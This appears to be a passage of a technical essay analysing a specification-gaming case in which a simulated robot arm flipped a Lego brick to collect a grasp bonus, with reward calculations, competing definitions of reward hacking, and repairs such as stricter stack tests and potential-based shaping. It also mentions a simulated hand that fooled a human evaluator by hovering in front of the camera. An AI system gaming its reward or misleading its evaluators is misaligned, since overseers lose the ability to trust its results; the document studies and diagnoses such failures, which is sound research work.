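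With the same dimensions, an upside-down brick on top of brick 2 has its bottom face 4.2 to 4.6 cm above the table, depending on whether its studs rest on the studs below or slot between them. That is about twice as high as when the upside-down brick lies on the table, so the reader had good reason to expect the stacked pose under a reward proportional to height. With a fixed bonus and a 3 cm threshold, a brick of this size would have earned the bonus upside down on brick 2, but not when simply flipped on the table.

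### What could explain the difference

The faulty version may have had a lower threshold. The team was still designing the reward at that point, and any threshold below about 2.3 cm would have rewarded a flip. Three years later, Krakovna may have given the figure from the finished reward. An error in the zero level would have had the same effect. For example, if the code measured heights from 0.8 cm below the table surface, an upside-down brick would have had a recorded height of 3.1 cm.

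Larger simulated bricks would also solve the problem if they were about a third bigger than real ones in each direction, which would bring $h + s$ up to 3 cm. Popov and colleagues write that they matched the simulated arm closely to the one in their laboratory, but they don't say the same about the bricks. They do call them Lego Duplo bricks, and a team hoping to move to real hardware would have had some reason to use the real size. A simplified brick with the right width but a taller body would also be enough.

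The measured point may have been a marker about 0.7 cm below the bottom face, in the empty space under an upright brick. After a flip, that marker would be just over 3 cm up. The simulator would have allowed this, since sites don't have to lie on the object they belong to, and "bottom face" would be a reasonable short description of such a marker. But an upright brick on the table would then have had a height below zero, which someone would probably have noticed.

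The brick may instead have ended up in some other pose, such as standing on its end. It would then pass the threshold by less than 2 mm, and the agent could collect the bonus without any further help from the arm. This requires a brick with four studs along its length, since the bottom face of a brick with two rows of two would be only 1.6 cm up in the same pose. "Flips" would also be an odd word for standing a brick on its end, and the pose would be unstable. If the weight is evenly distributed, tipping the brick about 17° towards its studs or its hollow side would knock it over.

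It is easier to imagine the brick leaning on something. If the arm turned brick 1 upside down and one end came to rest on brick 2, brick 1 would slope by at least 15° or so, and the middle of its bottom face would be at about 3 cm or a little higher. The fingers could also hold the brick at an angle. The arm would earn the bonus for as long as brick 1 stayed leaning on brick 2, but whether it settled there would depend on where the two bricks started, which varied between episodes.

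A lower threshold or larger bricks seem the more likely explanations, because either is consistent with the rest of the account, in which the arm turns the brick over, leaves it on its studs and receives the bonus at every step. The other poses require "flips" to mean something less than turning the brick upside down, or brick 2 to be in a convenient place. This is only a judgement about plausibility, and no published document settles it. The team's video can help with the pose, and a viewer could roughly estimate the brick's size by comparing it with the gripper, but the threshold was set in the unpublished code.

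## Why training settled on the flip

A flipped brick earned the grasp bonus, but a finished stack earned four times as much per step. The wrong reference point therefore only partly explains why training ended with the flip. The outcome also depended on how much each behaviour earned over a whole episode and how likely an untrained arm was to come across it. Popov and colleagues published weights only for their final reward, so any comparison has to assume that the faulty version used the same ones.

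### What a flip and a stack were worth

Under the simplest composite reward, the arm receives 0.25 for each step in which brick 1 counts as grasped and 1 for each step in which it sits on brick 2. Suppose the arm flips the brick at step 20 and then leaves it alone. It collects the bonus for the remaining 130 steps:

$$130 \times 0.25 = 32.5$$

An arm that lifts the brick at step 20 and finishes the stack at step 60 earns

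$$40 \times 0.25 + 90 \times 1 = 100$$

Stacking earns about three times as much as the flip. If the arm finishes the stack at step $b$, it earns $0.75 \times (150 - b)$ more than it would by flipping, so even a stack finished at step 140 earns 7.5 more. Under this reward the flip was a local optimum. An arm that already flips the brick can gain a few more steps of bonus by flipping it sooner, but it can only reach the return from stacking by behaving quite differently.

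Discounting doesn't change the order, because from step 20 onwards the stacking arm's reward is never lower than the flipping arm's. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting Lillicrap and colleagues used for the original algorithm, at step 20 the flip is worth 18.2 and the stack is worth 48.1.

The comparison comes out differently for an arm that often fails. If a failed attempt earns nothing, trying to stack beats flipping only once the arm succeeds about a third of the time. The exact figure depends on what a failure costs and how long a stack takes:

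| Assumptions | Success rate above which trying to stack earns more |
|---|---|
| The arm finishes the stack at step 60; a failed attempt earns nothing | 33 per cent |
| The same, with $\gamma = 0.99$ | 38 per cent |
| The arm finishes at step 60; in a failed attempt it still holds the brick for 40 steps | 25 per cent |
| The arm finishes at step 120; a failed attempt earns nothing | 59 per cent |

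Beginners are slow as well as clumsy, so the last row is probably closer to the situation early in training.

The full composite reward can make the flip even more attractive, because it includes a smooth term for the distance between brick 1 and its place on brick 2. The weight of that term is unpublished, but if it were 0.1 per centimetre, an upside-down brick lying 5 cm from that place would earn 0.447 per step, or 58 over 130 steps. A stack finished at step 60 would earn between 100 and 110, so the arm would have to succeed in more than half of its attempts for stacking to earn more than flipping.

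The flip would also have been hard to spot from the returns. Under the simplest composite reward, an arm that lifts the brick at step 20 and holds it in the air until the end earns 32.5, the same as an arm that flips it. Popov and colleagues regard a mean return over 100 as the sign of robust stacking. If the learning curve had levelled off near 32.5, they would have known that the arm wasn't stacking, but they would have had to watch it to find out whether it was holding the brick or had flipped it.

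All of this assumes that the faulty version also rewarded stacking. If the team was testing the grasp reward alone, flipping and lifting would have earned the same reward per step, and no other behavior would have earned more. Flipping would then have been optimal, as long as the arm could do it at least as quickly and reliably as lifting.

The sources don't make clear whether the robot was trained on the bonus alone or on a composite reward. Popov and colleagues write that the failures appeared while they were designing the components of the reward, which could mean they tried the components separately. Krakovna calls the bonus a shaping reward, a term that normally implies another reward for the complete task. Her wording makes a composite reward somewhat more likely, though she may have been describing only what the bonus was for.

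### Why the arm found the flip first

A person who knew these returns would practise stacking, but DDPG can't compare them until its replay buffer contains a stack, because the critic learns values only from recorded steps. Random movement rarely produces a stack, as the failed training with the sparse reward shows. The bonus for a flip was much easier to earn by chance.

To lift a brick, the arm has to put its fingers on opposite sides of it, close them, and keep them closed while the brick rises 3 cm. Grasping is difficult partly because of exploration, according to *First return, then explore* (2020), which describes a simulated robot arm that learned to put objects on shelves. The paper adds that roboticists often get round this by restricting the arm to positions that make a grasp more likely. Popov's team left all nine joint and finger speeds free.

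Random movement touches objects fairly often. In *Quality Diversity under Sparse Interaction and Sparse Reward*, Huber, Helenon and colleagues (2023) tried 400,000 random trajectories on each of ten pairings of a simulated gripper and an object. Only a few of the trajectories ended in a grasp, even though the controller closed the gripper as soon as it touched something. With a four-fingered hand and a cracker box, touching was easy but grasping was still hard. These results support the part of the explanation that says accidental grasps are rare. Huber and colleagues counted touches and grasps but not overturned objects, so their results don't show that accidental flips are common.

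*Learning by Playing* also hints at the order in which such an arm learns skills. Its simulated Jaco had separate rewards for touching, moving and stacking blocks, among other things. It learned to touch and move the blocks first and to stack them last. When the researchers trained a real arm to bring a block to a given place, the arm sometimes dragged or pushed the block with one finger instead of carrying it.

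A push doesn't always tip a brick over, however. If a finger pushes horizontally at height $z$ against a brick of width $a$, the brick tips instead of sliding only if the coefficient of friction with the table is greater than

$$\frac{a}{2z}$$

For a real Duplo brick, 3.2 cm wide and 1.9 cm tall, this comes to at least 0.83, which requires a fairly rough table. Popov and colleagues don't publish their friction setting. On a smoother table, the brick would tip only if something, such as brick 2, stopped it sliding, or if a clumsy grip raised one side and then slipped.

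The rest of the flip is easier once the brick is on its long side. The brick is stable there, so the arm can turn it over in two separate movements with any amount of fumbling in between. In that pose the brick is taller than it is wide, and a push near the top needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.3 to tip it further. The brick then lands on its studs or ends up upright again, depending on the direction of the push.

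The exploration noise may have helped. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that is correlated over time, so a joint pushed in one direction tends to keep moving that way for a while. At their settings, the correlation halves in a little over four steps, or about 0.2 seconds at the Jaco's step length. If Popov's team kept these settings, the arm's random movements would have included short shoves as well as trembling.

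An accidental flip also leaves far more reward in the replay buffer than an accidental lift. An untrained arm that happens to pick up the brick will probably drop it soon, since the noise also acts on the fingers. If it holds on for 5 steps, the lift earns 1.25. If the arm flips the brick at step 100, the bonus continues for the remaining 50 steps and comes to 12.5, unless the arm knocks the brick over again.

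The same persistence makes it hard for training to move away from the flip. Under the simpler composite rewards, once the brick is upside down, the agent earns 0.25 per step for almost any arm movement. The critic's estimate therefore hardly changes when one of the nine speeds goes up or down, so the actor receives almost no correction. The full composite reward does guide the actor, but at first it favours pushing the upside-down brick closer to brick 2.

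Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a similar process in a simulated two-legged robot that was supposed to run. His best guess is that the robot learned that falling forward was better than standing still, and did it so consistently that the behaviour was "burned in". It then learned that a backflip gave slightly more reward, and from there, moving along on its back was easier to learn than getting up and running. Irpan points out that training data come from the current policy. An arm that flips the brick early in most episodes spends the rest of them with an upside-down brick, so it gets little practice at lifting an upright one.

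Popov and colleagues don't describe how the arm's behavior developed in the training runs that ended in a flip, so this sequence is an inference from how the algorithm works. The arm learned to lift the brick when the reward was correct. For the sequence to hold under the faulty reward, the arm only had to find the flip before it learned to lift.

### Two other problems with the grasp bonus

Alongside the flip, Popov and colleagues report a grip unsuitable for stacking, which also involves the grasp bonus. The bonus is the same for every grip that keeps the brick high enough. If the fingers cover part of the underside, for example, the arm can collect 0.25 per step but can't press the brick onto another one. Popov and colleagues don't describe the unsuitable grip, but they note elsewhere that stacking depends critically on picking up the brick in a sensible way.

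To correct a bad grip, the arm has to give up the bonus for a while. Suppose it lifts the brick badly at step 20, lets go at step 60, picks it up properly at step 80 and finishes the stack at step 120. It earns 10 before letting go, nothing for the next 20 steps, another 10 while carrying the brick, and 30 for the stack. The total of 50 is more than the 32.5 it would earn by holding on, but an arm that lets go and then fails to pick the brick up again earns only 10.

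The arm that didn't stack the brick would have lost the grasp bonus before the stacking reward began. Let $\theta$ be the threshold for the bonus, $h$ the height of a brick without its studs, and $\Delta$ the half-height of the box in the stack test. If the formula uses the height of the bottom face, the gap between the two rewards is

$$\theta - h - \Delta$$

With the sizes assumed in the earlier worked episode, this is about 0.6 cm.

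An arm that holds the brick above the gap from step 60 until the end earns another 22.5 under the simplest composite reward. An arm that instead takes 5 steps to lower the brick through the gap earns 85 if the stack works and nothing if the brick falls off. Lowering the brick therefore earns more on average if it succeeds in more than about 26 per cent of attempts.

The smooth terms raise this figure. If the weight is again assumed to be 0.1 per centimetre, a brick held 2 cm above its place earns 0.49 per step under the full composite reward, or 44 over the last 90 steps. Even allowing for the 0.125 per step that the arm can earn by staying next to a fallen brick, it needs to succeed about 44 per cent of the time. Small exploratory movements also give the wrong signal, because the reward drops sharply if noise lowers the brick into the gap, and the arm would have to continue downwards, well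 aligned, to recover any of it.

Preventing the flip makes this problem worse when the bottom face is the reference point. An upside-down brick on the table has its bottom face at $h + s$, where $s$ is the height of the studs. An upright brick resting loosely on brick 2's studs has its bottom face at the same height, 2.3 cm for real bricks. A threshold low enough to keep giving the bonus until the bricks touch therefore also rewards a flip. If the designer raises the threshold to rule out the flip, the bonus ends before the bricks touch. The stack test can cover the remaining distance only if its box extends at least a stud's height above the final position, but then it also accepts a brick that the arm has put down loosely without pressing it on.

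We don't know whether the team met the two problems in this order or with the same version of the reward. But a designer who responded to the flip by only raising the threshold could easily have produced an arm that didn't put the brick down.

### Is the flip specification gaming?

To Irpan, reward hacking implies a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer intended. He considers this the exception. In his experience, the algorithm more often gets stuck in a poor local optimum because it strikes the wrong balance between trying new behaviour and repeating what already works.

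By this standard, the flip is not reward hacking under the composite reward, since it earns 32.5 and the intended stack earns 100. Yet Irpan himself lists the Lego case as an example of a badly designed reward, not a local optimum. This may be because his account mentions only a reward for lifting. Under that reward, a flip would have earned more than an intended lift if it took less time or failed less often.

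Krakovna drew a different distinction in her 2018 list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which is meant for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". She concedes that the category is somewhat vague. The arm that lifts the brick and holds it in the air forever earns the same as the flipping arm and is just as far from a stack. But it has grasped the brick, so the bonus rewards what the designers intended, and the behaviour is merely suboptimal. The flipping arm gets the bonus without grasping the brick, which seems a good reason to call the flip a hack, regardless of which behaviour earns the most.

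In their later article, Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviours to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". This is right for a grasp reward on its own, because even a perfect algorithm could have settled on the flip. With the composite reward, weak exploration was also part of the cause, because a better algorithm would have discovered that stacking earns three times as much. They also place the flip on a spectrum of unexpected solutions, at the opposite end from a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo, and admit that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

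Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a formal definition. They compare a *true reward*, which expresses what the designer wants, with a *proxy*, the reward that the algorithm optimises. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the average returns of a policy under the two rewards. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

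In other words, moving from one policy to the other can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. For the Lego task, we can take the sparse stacking reward as the true reward and the faulty composite reward as the proxy:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Flips the brick at step 20 | 32.5 | 0 |
| Lifts the brick at step 20 and holds it | 32.5 | 0 |
| Stacks by step 60 in one episode out of five, otherwise earns nothing | 20 | 18 |
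| Stacks by step 60 in every episode | 100 | 90 |

Comparing the flip with the unreliable stack shows that the proxy and true rewards are a hackable pair. An arm that gave up its occasional stacks for a guaranteed flip would increase its proxy return from 20 to 32.5 and lose all of its true return. Comparing the flip with the reliable stack doesn't show this, because the reliable stack earns more under both rewards.

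Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean any search that tends towards higher proxy reward, even if it doesn't find the best policy under the proxy. They point out that several well-known cases of reward hacking aren't optimal under the proxy. So the flip can still count as reward hacking despite its low return.

The definition covers too much. If the held brick replaces the flipped one, the same comparison shows that the composite reward is hackable even with the correct reference point. Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is almost unavoidable. Across all possible policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Their proof assumes finitely many states, which the Lego simulation doesn't have, but the table is enough to show that this pair is hackable. They call their definition arguably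 too strict and stress that a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, add a *base policy*, a reference behaviour for comparison with the trained policy. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less of the true reward than the base policy does.

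They argue that designers usually imagine some range of behaviour and write a reward that works for it, which fits the Lego case well. For example, a base policy might always keep the brick upright, with the brick on the table for 60 per cent of the steps, held for 20 per cent and stacked for the other 20 per cent. Ignoring discounting, the correlation between the composite reward (the proxy) and the stacking reward is then about 0.97. The wrong reference point doesn't lower this correlation because the brick never turns over. An arm that is trained on the proxy and flips the brick earns no stacking reward, which is less than the base policy earns, so this is reward hacking.

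The answer changes if the base policy is an untrained arm, which practically never stacks. Its true return is about 0, so the flipping arm can't do worse. If the untrained arm never stacks at all, its true reward doesn't vary and the correlation is undefined.

Laidlaw and colleagues call the *proxy* hackable only if an optimal policy for it does worse than the base policy. Under the composite reward, an optimal policy stacks the brick, so the arm's behaviour can be reward hacking even though the proxy isn't hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition using only the optimal policy, so the flip under the composite reward no longer counts as reward hacking.

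The disagreement is mostly about what to compare the flip with. Irpan compares it with the intended solution, Laidlaw and colleagues compare it with a base policy, and Skalse and colleagues allow a comparison between any two policies. Krakovna's criterion is the least precise of the four, but it is the only one that distinguishes the flipped brick from the held one under the composite reward, and the wrong reference point produced exactly that difference.

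However, correcting the reference point would not have been enough to produce a stack. When Popov and colleagues rewarded reaching, grasping and stacking without the smooth terms, and started every episode with both bricks on the table, the arm learned to grasp brick 1 but not to stack it.

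## How the reward was repaired

Popov and colleagues never say what they did about the flip, and their appendix gives only the final reward. They blame a wrong reference point for the flip, so they presumably moved it, and they may also have raised the threshold for the grasp bonus. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a stricter description of a finished stack. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) had already described a kind of shaping reward under which flipping the block would have earned the agent almost nothing extra, even with the wrong reference point.

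### The final reward and the flipped brick

The appendix has a separate symbol for the height in the corrected grasp test, so the team may have measured it at a point other than the centre of brick 1, such as the origin of the brick's body in MuJoCo. The centre would have been the obvious choice, since the other tests already use it.

If the simulated bricks were the size of real ones, an upside-down brick on the table fails the 3 cm test whether the team measured height at the bottom face, the centre or the lowest point, because each is at most 2.3 cm up. The arm then receives a reward of at most 0.125 per step for keeping its gripper near the brick, the same as it would receive next to an upright brick.

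Moving the reference point to the centre is a much safer repair than raising the threshold alone, because it would still work with larger simulated bricks. With the height measured at the bottom face, the flip would earn the bonus again once the bricks were about 1.3 times the real size, compared with 2.3 times if the height were measured at the centre.

Neither change deals with a brick standing on its end. A brick with two rows of four studs passes the 3 cm test at both points in that position. Popov and colleagues do not report this behaviour, and an untrained arm is unlikely to balance a brick that way often.

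### An upside-down brick on top of brick 2

The final reward is less secure against an arm that puts brick 1 on brick 2 the wrong way up. The stack test looks only at the position of brick 1's centre, so it can detect a wrong orientation only if the centre ends up in the wrong place. With real Duplo dimensions, and with the sides of the two bricks parallel, the errors in centimetres are:

| How brick 1 rests on brick 2 | Centre too high by | Centre off to the side by |
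|---|---|---|
| Upright and pressed on | 0 | 0 |
| Upright but loose on top of the studs | 0.36 | Little or nothing |
| Upside down, studs between studs | 0.36 | At least 0.9 |
| Upside down, studs on studs | 0.72 | Little or nothing |
| On its long side | 1.0 | Little or nothing |

The sideways error in the third row comes from the width of the studs, since two studs can stand side by side only if their centres are at least one stud's width apart. The heights are based on a stud height of 1.8 mm for regular Lego, doubled for Duplo. OrionRobots, a hobby robotics site, lists 1.7 mm, which would lower the errors for the upside-down brick to 0.34 and 0.68 cm.

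Popov and colleagues don't publish the half-height of the stack box. At 0.3 cm, the box would reject every row except the first. At 0.8 cm, it would accept an upside-down brick balanced stud on stud, and the arm would earn the full reward of 1 per step. At 1.1 cm, it would even accept a brick lying on its side.

The team may have had a reason to make the box tall. If they had still measured the grasp height at the bottom face, the box would have needed a half-height of about 1.1 cm to close the gap between the grasp bonus and the stacking reward. With the height measured at the centre, just over 0.1 cm would have been enough. The corrected reference point would therefore have helped with the upside-down stack too, because the team could keep the box small.

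With a small box, an upside-down brick on brick 2 would still count as grasped, because even its centre is at least 3.2 cm above the table. The full composite reward for this is nearly 0.5 per step, about half that for a real stack. However, the arm would have to turn the brick over as well as carry it, which takes more work than stacking it correctly and earns less reward.

The contact sensor that Popov and colleagues suggest for a real brick 2 would not confirm that the bricks are stacked correctly, because an upside-down brick also touches brick 2. A test of whether the bricks hold together would be better. The later DeepMind bricks described in *dm_control* (2020) snap together only when they are properly aligned and pressed.

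### What the arm learned from each reward

Popov and colleagues compared the sparse reward with the three composite rewards on the full task. In one set of runs, every episode began with both bricks on the table. In another, some episodes began with brick 1 already in the gripper.

| Reward | Both bricks always start on the table | Brick 1 sometimes starts in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | No learning | No learning |
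| Grasp shaping | The arm learns to grasp, but very slowly | Some agents learn the full task |
| Reach and grasp shaping | The arm learns to grasp much sooner, but not to stack | Better results than from the table |
| Full composite shaping | The arm learns the full task | The arm learns faster and more reliably |

The first column shows that a correct grasp bonus achieves little by itself. It rewards the arm for holding brick 1 anywhere above 3 cm, so once the arm can lift, moving towards brick 2 earns nothing extra until the arm stacks the bricks by chance. Adding a reward for reaching brick 1 shortens the search for a grasp but not the search for a stack. Only the smooth terms reward the arm for bringing brick 1 closer to its destination, and with them the team trained the full task in fewer than 10 million steps.

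They then tested trained policies from 1,000 random starts per task:

| Task | Success rate | Failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 99.2% | 8 |
| StackInHand | 98.2% | 18 |
| Stack | 95.5% | 45 |

If the full task were just the two halves in sequence, with independent failures, we would expect about 26 failures. There were 45, too many to attribute to chance. One plausible reason is that in StackInHand the brick starts in a suitable grip, while in the full task the arm has to stack with whatever grip it has found. The arm also has to complete both halves within 7.5 seconds.

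These figures are good evidence that the final reward could produce a working controller. They are weaker evidence about the flip, because Popov and colleagues don't report a run that differs from a successful one only in the reference point. They also don't say how they counted successes. If they used the stack test from the reward, the 95.5 per cent would include any wrong pose that the test accepts. Their video shows trained policies at work, but a viewer can check far fewer than a thousand episodes by eye.

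### Starting episodes closer to the goal

Popov and colleagues concede that shaping rewards are easy to get wrong, and then introduce their other approach, which changes where episodes start. In the version with the best results, a controller that can already do the task begins each episode as a demonstrator. It runs for a random number of steps, between one and the number it usually needs to finish, and then the learning agent takes over from wherever the arm and bricks are.

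Some of these episodes start with brick 1 just above brick 2, where a small accidental movement can complete the stack. If the demonstrator needs 60 steps and the program picks each starting step equally often, a sixth of the episodes start within ten steps, or half a second, of the finish. The critic soon gives those situations a high value. An arm that starts a little earlier then only has to reach one of them, so learning works back from the finished stack to the bricks on the table.

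Popov and colleagues combined these starts with the sparse reward and shortened the training episodes from 150 steps to 50. They still tested with 150 steps and with both bricks on the table. All the agents learned a robust policy within a million steps, which is about 20,000 of the short episodes, or 52 minutes of movement on 16 arms. The sparse reward has no grasp bonus, so it no longer matters where the height of a grasped brick is measured, and an arm that flips the brick gets 0.

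The sparse reward failed when episodes started with the brick either on the table or in the gripper. This is surprising because the critic could in principle have learned from the gripper starts that a held brick is valuable, and this high value would have worked like a grasp bonus. But nothing guided the arm from the table to that state, so it had to reach the brick, close its fingers and lift by chance. When starts are spread along the whole movement, the arm no longer has to complete such a long sequence by chance.

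The method needs a demonstrator, which can be a person or a trained policy. This experiment used a trained policy, but Popov and colleagues don't say how they trained it. They probably used one of the composite rewards, since the sparse reward had not worked from the table. If so, somebody still had to get the grasp bonus right. The million steps also don't include the demonstrator's training. The approach is more attractive if a person can show the robot what to do. Nair and colleagues later used demonstrations in this role, and their simulated arm learned to stack blocks from a sparse reward. They report that their method sped up learning about tenfold.

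The sparse reward also depends on the same stack test, which doesn't check the brick's orientation. The test would still accept an upside-down brick, but starting the agent near correct stacks makes that outcome less likely, because the agent gets most of its early practice with an upright brick.

### A stricter description of the stack

Krakovna and colleagues propose a more complete specification, which would also require the top face of brick 1 to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to be aligned with the top face of brick 2.

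Height can't replace these conditions, because the bottom face of a flipped brick on the table is higher than the bottom face of brick 1 in a finished stack.

Krakovna and colleagues give no formulas, but the measurements the team already had are enough to write some. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be arrows of length 1 that point out of the two bricks in the direction of their studs. The top face of brick 1 is above its bottom face when the vertical part of $u_1$ is positive. To check that the faces are parallel and the right way round, we can require

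$$u_1 \cdot u_2 > \cos\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest angle we are willing to accept between the bricks. The product is 1 for a correct stack, 0 for a brick on its side and −1 for one that is upside down. With $\alpha$ = 10° the threshold is 0.985. Together with the existing box for the centre, this makes a stack test that an upside-down brick can't pass, however tall the box is.

"Aligned" is still ambiguous. Two four-by-two-stud bricks also fit together when the upper one crosses the lower one at a right angle, and this arrangement satisfies the formula. Whether the formula should allow it depends on what the designer wants to build.

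Checking the orientation of brick 1 can also improve the grasp bonus. If the bonus depends only on the height of the bottom face, a threshold high enough to exclude the flip ends the bonus before the bricks meet. If the brick must also be roughly upright, the threshold can drop to, say, 1.8 cm, and the arm keeps the bonus even once the bricks are stacked.

Requiring the brick's top to be above its bottom still leaves a loophole. A brick four studs long that leans on something at 45° meets this requirement, and the middle of its bottom face is more than 2 cm above the table. Limiting the tilt to 30° closes the loophole, because the middle of the face can then rise to only 1.6 cm while the brick touches the table. An arm could still earn the bonus by balancing the upright brick on the back of its fingers.

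The stricter description doesn't help the arm find a stack, because a reward given only for meeting it is at least as hard to obtain by accident as the original sparse reward. Krakovna and colleagues warn that it is easy to leave out one of the criteria. They also discuss learning the reward from human feedback, because people often find it easier to judge a result than to define it. But they describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the human evaluator think it was grasping the object.

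### Rewarding progress only once

The grasp bonus was so valuable to the flipping arm because it came at every step. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping rewards can change the optimal policy unless they are *potential-based*. In this method the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. On moving from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives its normal reward plus

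$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent therefore gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses about the same amount when it moves back. Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ leaves the optimal policies unchanged. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

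*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the work of Ng and colleagues, illustrates the idea with a bicycle that should ride to a goal. Each move has a reward of −1. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, one move forward and one back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent does better by moving back and forth than by reaching the goal. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the way, the move back subtracts another 3, and the same two moves earn 2 − 4 = −2. Klassen adds that the problem has occurred in practice. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal without penalising it for driving away, and it circled the starting point.

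For the Lego task, suppose we keep the sparse reward for stacking and set the potential at 0.25 whenever brick 1 counts as grasped or stacked, and at 0 otherwise. We leave the wrong reference point in place, so a flipped brick still counts as grasped. Without discounting ($\gamma$ = 1), the returns are:

| Behaviour | Return with the grasp bonus at every step | Return with the potential |
|---|---|---|
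| Flips the brick at step 20 and leaves it | 32.5 | 0.25 |
| Lifts the brick at step 20 and holds it | 32.5 | 0.25 |
| Lifts the brick at step 20 and drops it at step 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Lifts the brick at step 20 and stacks it by step 60 | 100 | 90.25 |

The arm gets a reward of 0.25 only once for flipping the brick. If it turns the brick upright again, it loses the 0.25, so it can't accumulate reward by flipping the brick repeatedly.

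Under the original bonus, trying to stack yielded more reward than flipping only if about a third of the attempts succeeded. With the potential, one success in 361 attempts is enough. The same change removes most of the incentive behind the other two failures Popov and colleagues describe. An arm with a bad grip loses 0.25 once by letting go, instead of losing 0.25 for every step until it has picked the brick up again. An arm that hovers above the stack no longer gains any reward by waiting.

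The remaining 0.25 comes from the time limit. When we add up $F$ over an episode, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything between the first and last states cancels. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the result for an episode of $H$ steps:

$$R' = R + \gamma^H\,\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Here $R$ is the return without shaping and $R'$ the return with it, both discounted. An arm can still gain a little by ending the episode in a state with a high potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this gain could change the optimal policy, so the last state's potential must be zero. With that correction, the flipping arm loses its 0.25 in the final step and ends with exactly 0. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic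 RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that in tasks where only the goal is rewarded, all episodes that miss the goal then have the same return. Flipping the brick, holding it and never moving would therefore all give the same return.

Discounting has a similar effect. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the arm receives 0.2475 for the flip and then loses 0.0025 for every step the brick stays upside down. If the episode never ended, the discounted losses would add up to 0.2475 and cancel the gain. This case applies to the critic because its target in Popov and colleagues' pseudocode has no special rule for the last step of an episode.

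The order of the policies is guaranteed to stay the same even if the potential is wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which uses a model that interprets images to help supply the potential, stresses this point.

If the designer had made the Lego mistake inside a potential, flipping would not have become better than stacking. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* adds that the potential can change during training, so a designer who noticed the mistake partway through could correct it without starting again.

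A wrong potential can still waste a lot of practice. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning algorithms, shaping with a potential has the same effect as using that potential as the initial estimate of each state's value. In the Lego example, the agent would begin as if it valued a flipped brick 0.25 more than an upright one. It would try flips early and have to learn that they don't help it stack the bricks.

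The designer can't avoid this by keeping the potential small. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state, which for a well-held brick could be several dozen points. A potential of 0.25 offers little guidance by comparison. Raising it to 25 would guide the arm much more strongly towards a grasp, but with the wrong reference point it would guide the arm just as strongly towards the flip.

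Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistake in the reward for the finished task. If an upside-down brick passes the stack test, it still earns the reward after shaping. The theorem concerns which policy is best, but Popov's team also needed the algorithm to find that policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, treats such guarantees as conditional in systems with replay buffers and learned critics, and DDPG has both.

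*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot learning to run, observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping rewards, which lack the guarantee. Popov and colleagues also used direct shaping rewards.

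## How later stacking rewards are written and checked

Later stacking tasks still take object positions from the simulator, but their designers rarely treat height alone as proof of a grasp. Some check for contact, some track the object's lowest point, and some query the simulator for whether the gripper is holding the object. None of these checks is complete, and several would accept an upside-down Duplo brick on top of another.

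### DeepMind's later stacking tasks

In 2018, *Learning by Playing* replaced the Duplo bricks with simulated wooden toy blocks, a red cube with 5 cm sides and a green block measuring 5 by 5 by 8 cm. A cube has no right way up, so turning it over makes no difference to the task. The stacking reward doesn't use height, so it wouldn't matter that a flip would raise a marker fixed to one face by 5 cm. The arm earns a reward of 1 when the red cube is touching another object but not the robot or the ground. With only two blocks on the table, the cube can stay in that position only if the green block is supporting it.

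The printed formula has its condition reversed. It multiplies three factors, for a block being clear of the ground, clear of the robot and in contact with the other block, and gives a reward of 1 when the product is 0. As written, it would reward every arrangement except a stack. The description in the main text is clearly the intended one.

The method also keeps the shaping rewards apart from the task reward. Popov and colleagues combined the grasp bonus and the stacking reward in one return, so the reward for a flip could compete with the reward for a stack. In *Learning by Playing*, each reward has its own policy, and a scheduler chooses which policy controls the arm for the next 180 steps. All the policies learn from the same recorded experience. If one of the 13 auxiliary rewards had a wrong reference point, the arm might waste practice time on flips, but the flips would add nothing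 to the stacking policy's return. With 36 simulated arms, the better version learned to stack in fewer than 5,000 episodes per arm.

One auxiliary reward pays when the first block is above the second. It compares the lowest point of the first with the highest point of the second:

$$\min\nolimits_z(\text{block 1}) \ge \max\nolimits_z(\text{block 2})$$

Tipping a block that lies on the table can't satisfy this test, because its lowest point stays at table height.

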